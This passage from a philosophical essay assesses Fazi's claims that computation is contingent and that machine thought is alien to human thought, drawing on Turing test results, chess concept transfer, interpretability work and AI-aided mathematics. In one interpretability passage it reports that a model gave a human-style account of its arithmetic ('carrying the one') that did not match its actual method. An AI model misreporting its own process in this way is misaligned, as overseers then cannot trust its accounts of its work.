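Hansen (2024), in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*, welcomes Fazi's attempt at reconciliation but disagrees with how she does it. He points out that for Whitehead every occasion has a physical and a mental side, and the mental side originates in the physical. Fazi agrees that computations have both, but she locates their special contingency in the formal side alone. Hansen asks whether a computation would then be contingent before it happened, or even if it never happened. He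 thinks this cannot be right, because contingency results from a particular event settling what was open, and "there is no contingency-in-itself". Each such event also involves data, hardware and electricity. Treating the formal part as the whole is therefore an example of what Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, mistaking an abstraction for the real thing.

Like Euclid's algorithm, this criticism shows the gap between a fact about formal systems and a fact about a particular run. It is strongest for readers who accept Whitehead's system, but Hansen himself doesn't accept all of it. He regards pure potentiality as Whitehead's mistake, a remnant of Platonism, so Fazi could answer that she follows Whitehead more faithfully than Hansen does on this point.

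Hansen's alternative doesn't make the run any less determinate. The voltages in the chip differ slightly from one run to the next, but engineers design chips so that these differences don't affect the answer, which is still 6. Hansen also gives up much of what Fazi wanted. If computation is contingent because it is a concrete process, then a kettle coming to the boil is contingent for the same reason, and rules have little to do with it. Hansen does allow for a formal contribution, but only as one factor among others.

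Hansen also quotes the computer scientist A. A. Cavia, who suggests a different repair based on intuitionism, the school of mathematics on which a statement is true only once someone has a way of constructing a proof of it. Mathematical truth then has a history, and carrying out a procedure can settle something that was not settled before. This gives Fazi a much better link between logic and time than the incomputable does on its own, and it might work for questions that no known method can decide. It would not help with the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, because intuitionists accept that a question already has a definite answer if we have a method guaranteed to find it, and Euclid supplied one more than two thousand years ago.

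### All computation is generative

Even if Fazi's argument succeeded, it would apply to every program. Fazi insists on this, writing in *Machines That Create* that the book set out to show that "all computation is generative". She notes that the adjective has a narrower meaning in "generative AI", where it refers to the kind of statistical model involved. In her sense, a program that divides 48 by 18 is as much an example of generative computation as a chatbot writing a poem. Her argument therefore doesn't explain why the poem seems more original than the result of the division.

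The opposite view is just as sweeping. According to Sack, Aden Evens argues in *The Digital and Its Discontents* (2024) that the digital has no room for contingency or creativity, because everything in it reduces to bits and strict logic. Sack answers that one might as well say English literature consists only of twenty-six letters. This comparison gives a good reason to expect new results from fixed parts, and it requires no metaphysics, but it does not show that the rules themselves contain anything indeterminate, which is what Fazi claims.

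The run of Euclid's algorithm produces neither of the kinds of novelty that matter in the article. The answer is not a new result, and the method is not a new kind of thinking, since schoolchildren can carry it out. The event is new, because this particular run has never happened before, but in Whitehead's philosophy every occasion is new in that sense, including those that make up a stone.

The argument faces a further difficulty if the novelty is supposed to belong to machines in particular. Turing modeled his machine on a human clerk, and his limit applies to the procedure, whoever or whatever carries it out. If the contingency lies in the procedure, it is equally present when a person works through Euclid's steps with a pencil. If it lies only in the electronic process, it depends on the physical side of computing, as Hansen says, and is no longer purely formal.

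## Whether machine thought is alien to human thought

If a rule is just as contingent when a person follows it with a pencil, Fazi needs another way to distinguish machine thought from human thought. In the 2019 article she calls machine thought "dramatically alien" to human thought, relying mainly on the examples of Deep Blue and neural networks that nobody can interpret. Her later work develops the claim, first for networks that recognize images or play Go, and then for language models.

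### Representations without a common measure

Greek mathematicians called two lengths, such as the side and diagonal of a square, incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend independently applied the word to successive scientific theories whose concepts and methods do not match. Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, applies it to people and neural networks, which in her view form abstractions that no common standard can measure.

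A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each layer computes new numbers for the next. Training adjusts the connections between units until the last layer gives the desired answer. Fazi's example is a network that learns to recognize a handwritten zero. A person might describe a zero as an upright oval. The network gets thousands of scans, each a grid of numbers showing how light or dark each pixel is, and finds complex patterns in them. Fazi argues that people would not and could not have abstracted these patterns.

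But people wrote those zeros and labeled them, and training continues until the network's classifications largely match their labels, so the network learns a familiar concept by a strange method. AlphaGo Zero is a better example for Fazi. This program from the AI company DeepMind learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without using any human games. Its makers described its performance as superhuman, but Fazi prefers "non-human or inhuman" because she doesn't think human and machine intelligence can be measured on the same scale.

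Fazi criticizes explainable AI, the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable. One large program, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, pairs more interpretable models with interfaces that translate their workings for users. Fazi objects that this approach assumes the machine's abstractions have human equivalents. She writes that two parties need some common experience to share an abstraction, and that people and machines have none. Researchers who examine a system's inner workings may therefore find nothing they can translate into human terms.

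Fazi thinks human and machine thought can be compared. Following Kuhn, she distinguishes translating a term, which means finding its equivalent in another language, from interpreting it, which means making it intelligible. A person can learn to use a foreign word that has no equivalent in their own language. She therefore considers the comparison necessary, though it will always be partial.

Fazi's conclusion depends mostly on the premise about common experience, which she asserts without much argument. The Greek example also supports less than she needs. Nobody can write the diagonal of a square as an exact fraction of its side, but anyone can see that it is longer and can calculate the ratio to as many decimal places as they like.

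### A world inside the language model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It represents tokens as long lists of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to tokens that people use in similar ways. The model has never seen the sea, so critics say that its sentences about the sea refer to nothing and only imitate language.

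In *The Computational Search for Unity*, Fazi (2024) accepts that such models lack reference but does not accept that their language is fake. She argues that a model builds its own representational reality, "not the world as such but a world", from the relations among its representations. She writes that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" but will not connect either word with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

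Fazi takes the idea of synthesis from Immanuel Kant, who used it to describe how the mind combines many representations into one whole. In her view, a language model also searches for unity, but the unity belongs to a structure, not a conscious self. She therefore wants "synthetic media", a common name for AI-generated content, to mean media that something has put together rather than artificial media.

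### Denson's objection

Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees with Fazi that language models produce real language, but he denies that they have a separate world. He draws on a 1974 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who attacked the idea that people with different languages or theories might live in different worlds. The argument goes roughly as follows:

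1. A wholly different conceptual scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours.
2. If translation failed completely, we would have no reason to think we were dealing with a language.
3. If it failed in places, we could identify those places only against a background of agreement.
4. So anything we can recognize as language must be largely about the world we already share.

Denson applies this to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. When a model cites a book that does not exist, we call the citation a mistake because we take it to be about real books. If the citation were about another world, we could not tell that it was wrong.

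He also explains how a system without senses could refer to anything. The people who wrote its training text had senses, and their beliefs collectively shape its output, though no single belief is carried over unchanged. He doubts that a model trained on enough Mediterranean literature would be much worse than most speakers at associating "mare" with childhood memories of summers by the sea.

Fazi could point out that the lists of numbers inside the model are nothing like words. Denson grants that nobody can translate between the two, but he doesn't count this as a failure of translation, because he sees no reason to regard the numbers as a language. He compares them to the electrochemical activity in a brain, which is essential to speech but is not itself speech. The comparison is also a problem for *Beyond Human*, because if a mismatch between inner workings and words were enough to make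 a thinker alien, we would all be alien to one another.

Davidson's argument, though, applies only to things that use language, so we cannot use it to determine whether AlphaGo Zero's way of representing a Go board is alien. It also relies on what a speaker says, and a model could write perfectly intelligible English even if much of the process that produces it has no counterpart in us.

### Fazi's reply

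Fazi answered Denson the same year in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*. She first corrects his account of her position. She holds that a model's language is real because all language production, human or not, combines representations into unified structures, not because the model combines them as a human mind does. She reserves judgment on whether models understand anything. She rejects the theory that the mind is a computer, but wants to explore the reverse idea, that computation might be a kind of mind.

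Fazi replies that Davidson misread Kuhn and Feyerabend as relativists. In his later work, Kuhn treated incommensurability as "local", affecting groups of related terms rather than whole languages. Two speakers might then communicate well and still divide part of their subject into categories that do not match. Feyerabend thought people could overcome such difficulties through practice and immersion. On this reading, we can recognize a model's output as language and understand much of it without sharing all its categories.

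Fazi interprets hallucinations differently from Denson. In her view, it is the human reader who finds a false citation plausible and then discovers that it is false. The model has produced a probable continuation, as it always does, so nothing has gone wrong in its operation. People and machines share tokens, she writes, but "not necessarily" their meaning. Denson would bring the machine into our world, whereas Fazi counts three worlds, one belonging to machines, one to people and a third that they share. Visitors from another planet would similarly still come from their own world while we worked out how to cooperate with them.

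Denson also suggested replacing Kant with the idea, from Edmund Husserl and the early Jean-Paul Sartre, that experience comes together before there is any self to represent it. He thought this would suit a machine with no self. Fazi answers that Kant's subject is a logical condition of knowledge and need not be human. She adds that computers work entirely on representations, so any account of them must include representation. She thinks an idea taken from lived experience would make the machine seem more human, not less.

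Local incommensurability is a good answer to Davidson, whose target was total failure of translation. But it is a weaker claim than the one in *Beyond Human*, where Fazi wanted to develop "a radical version of the concept" and derived the gap from the absence of any shared experience, which would affect every term equally. If the gap is local, she has to show where it lies, and this requires evidence about particular systems.

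Fazi's account of hallucinations has a related problem. She says that, from the model's perspective, its outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its own representations. Since those representations help produce everything the model writes, she would have to explain how an output could fail to cohere with them. If an output could not be false, it is hard to see what calling it true adds.

### Machine learning as evidence

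Fazi uses machine learning as evidence of alien thought, which is in tension with her later view of it as an imitation of human learning. In *Machines That Create*, she compares it to a child learning what a dog is from a few dogs, although the machine needs many more examples and generalizes less well. She notes that this is only a partial account of human learning, and she gives it to illustrate a popular rationale for machine learning.

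The two descriptions are partly compatible, because an attempt to copy something can produce something else. But in the 2019 article, Fazi says that machine thought is new because it is deductive and axiomatic. Machine learning is inductive, drawing general rules from examples, so a machine-learning system that people cannot read is poor evidence that deduction is alien to human thought.

Fazi could reply that a neural network still follows fixed rules of arithmetic at every step. It does, but so does a program that any student can read. A network is hard to understand because of what it has learned, and a language model has learned mostly from people.

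### The Turing test since 2019

The article also says that a computer can win at chess and still fail the Turing test, for the same reason that we will not find human intuition in its operations. Computers have since passed the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a three-party version, in which each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was human. After five minutes, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes this as the first time anyone had found models judged human as often as actual humans under Turing's framework.

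PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that judges often chose GPT-4.5 as the human when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, but only 36 percent of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. Bergen's explanation for the drop in GPT-4.5's score was that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. In a follow-up with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5, again playing a character, 59 percent of the time.

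Results depend a good deal on the test conditions. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes an earlier and much larger game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and recognized the bots only 60 percent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish where the researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, but in 36 games the judges' final answers were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided. Speech was harder for machines, and none of the systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed a spoken version. Listeners judged real human conversations to be human up to 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

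The machine's task is to do what people already do, so these results don't show that it produces anything new or thinks in a new way. They also don't show that it thinks as we do, since the judges saw only its answers. But Fazi can no longer use failure at the test as a sign that machine thought differs from human thought. The drop in performance without instructions helps her a little, because it suggests that the human manner is a role the model plays when given a description of it.

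### Learning chess from a machine

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested incommensurability more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* by taking ideas from a machine and seeing whether people could learn them. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that had taught itself chess, also without human games. They looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to its choice of one line of play over another. They kept the directions that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that another copy of the network could learn from examples.

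Four leading grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better after studying the solutions. The study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The result still counts against the idea that people cannot grasp a machine's abstractions because they do not share its experience. The grandmasters learned through immersion in examples, much as Feyerabend recommended.

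The researchers had already discarded the concepts that the second network could not learn, so they may have removed any unteachable concepts before the grandmasters saw them. A player who finds the right move may also have chosen it on a different basis than the machine did. In Kuhn's terms, the grandmasters interpreted the concepts, but the test cannot show that they translated them.

Of all these cases, AlphaZero has the best claim to both kinds of novelty. It found ideas that strong players did not have, and it did not get them from human games. But people invented chess and defined winning, and the players' improvement suggests that the new thinking was close enough to theirs to be useful.

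### Reading a language model's reasoning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They built a substitute for parts of the network from units that were easier to label, mapped how these units affected one another, and checked the map by changing units in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. Replacing it with the equivalent for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

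The model's arithmetic was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out that the last digit must be 5, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model imitated a human explanation and described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, although it had not used that method. This supports Fazi's view that we should not judge the process by the human-like text. But her stronger claim, that there may be nothing to translate, fails here, because the method can be explained in one sentence and a person could use it.

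The same researchers also found units that responded to an idea such as smallness whether the prompt was in English, French or Chinese. Denson would expect this from a system that learned from people describing the same world. Fazi could answer that she meant the internal connection between "sea" and "mare".

The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On the rest, the model's reasoning could be alien, or it could be ordinary reasoning that their tools were too crude to detect. People also had to name the units, which favors concepts they already have names for. The study therefore shows that parts of a model are readable, but not how much of the model is readable.

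### New results in mathematics

Mathematics provides much clearer cases of new results. In July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions.

The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, describes how the map stretches space near each point. In this example it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. To refute this, one needs a polynomial map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same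 place, since no map can undo that.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Because it is so quick to verify, people can see that the conjecture is false without trusting the machine or understanding how it works, which makes this an unusually clear case of a new result. Whether or not Lovelace was right that the Analytical Engine could not anticipate any mathematical truth, people working with this model obtained one that they had not anticipated.

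The discovery is weaker evidence of a new kind of thinking. If the model probably didn't use brute force, it wasn't just a larger Deep Blue, but human mathematicians don't work by brute force either, and the model had learned from their writing. Skill at guessing which maps are worth trying would explain the discovery without any alien form of thought. The finished example can't show whether the model's thinking was alien, because it would look the same whoever had found it.

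The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a similar case with more human involvement. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after working with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

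The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and a 76,000-line version followed within a week. Nobody could read 17 million lines, but that may be due more to their length than to alien concepts. Every line follows from the rules, as Fazi would want. But Lean checks only that each step is valid, and a valid step can come from a familiar way of thinking or a new one.
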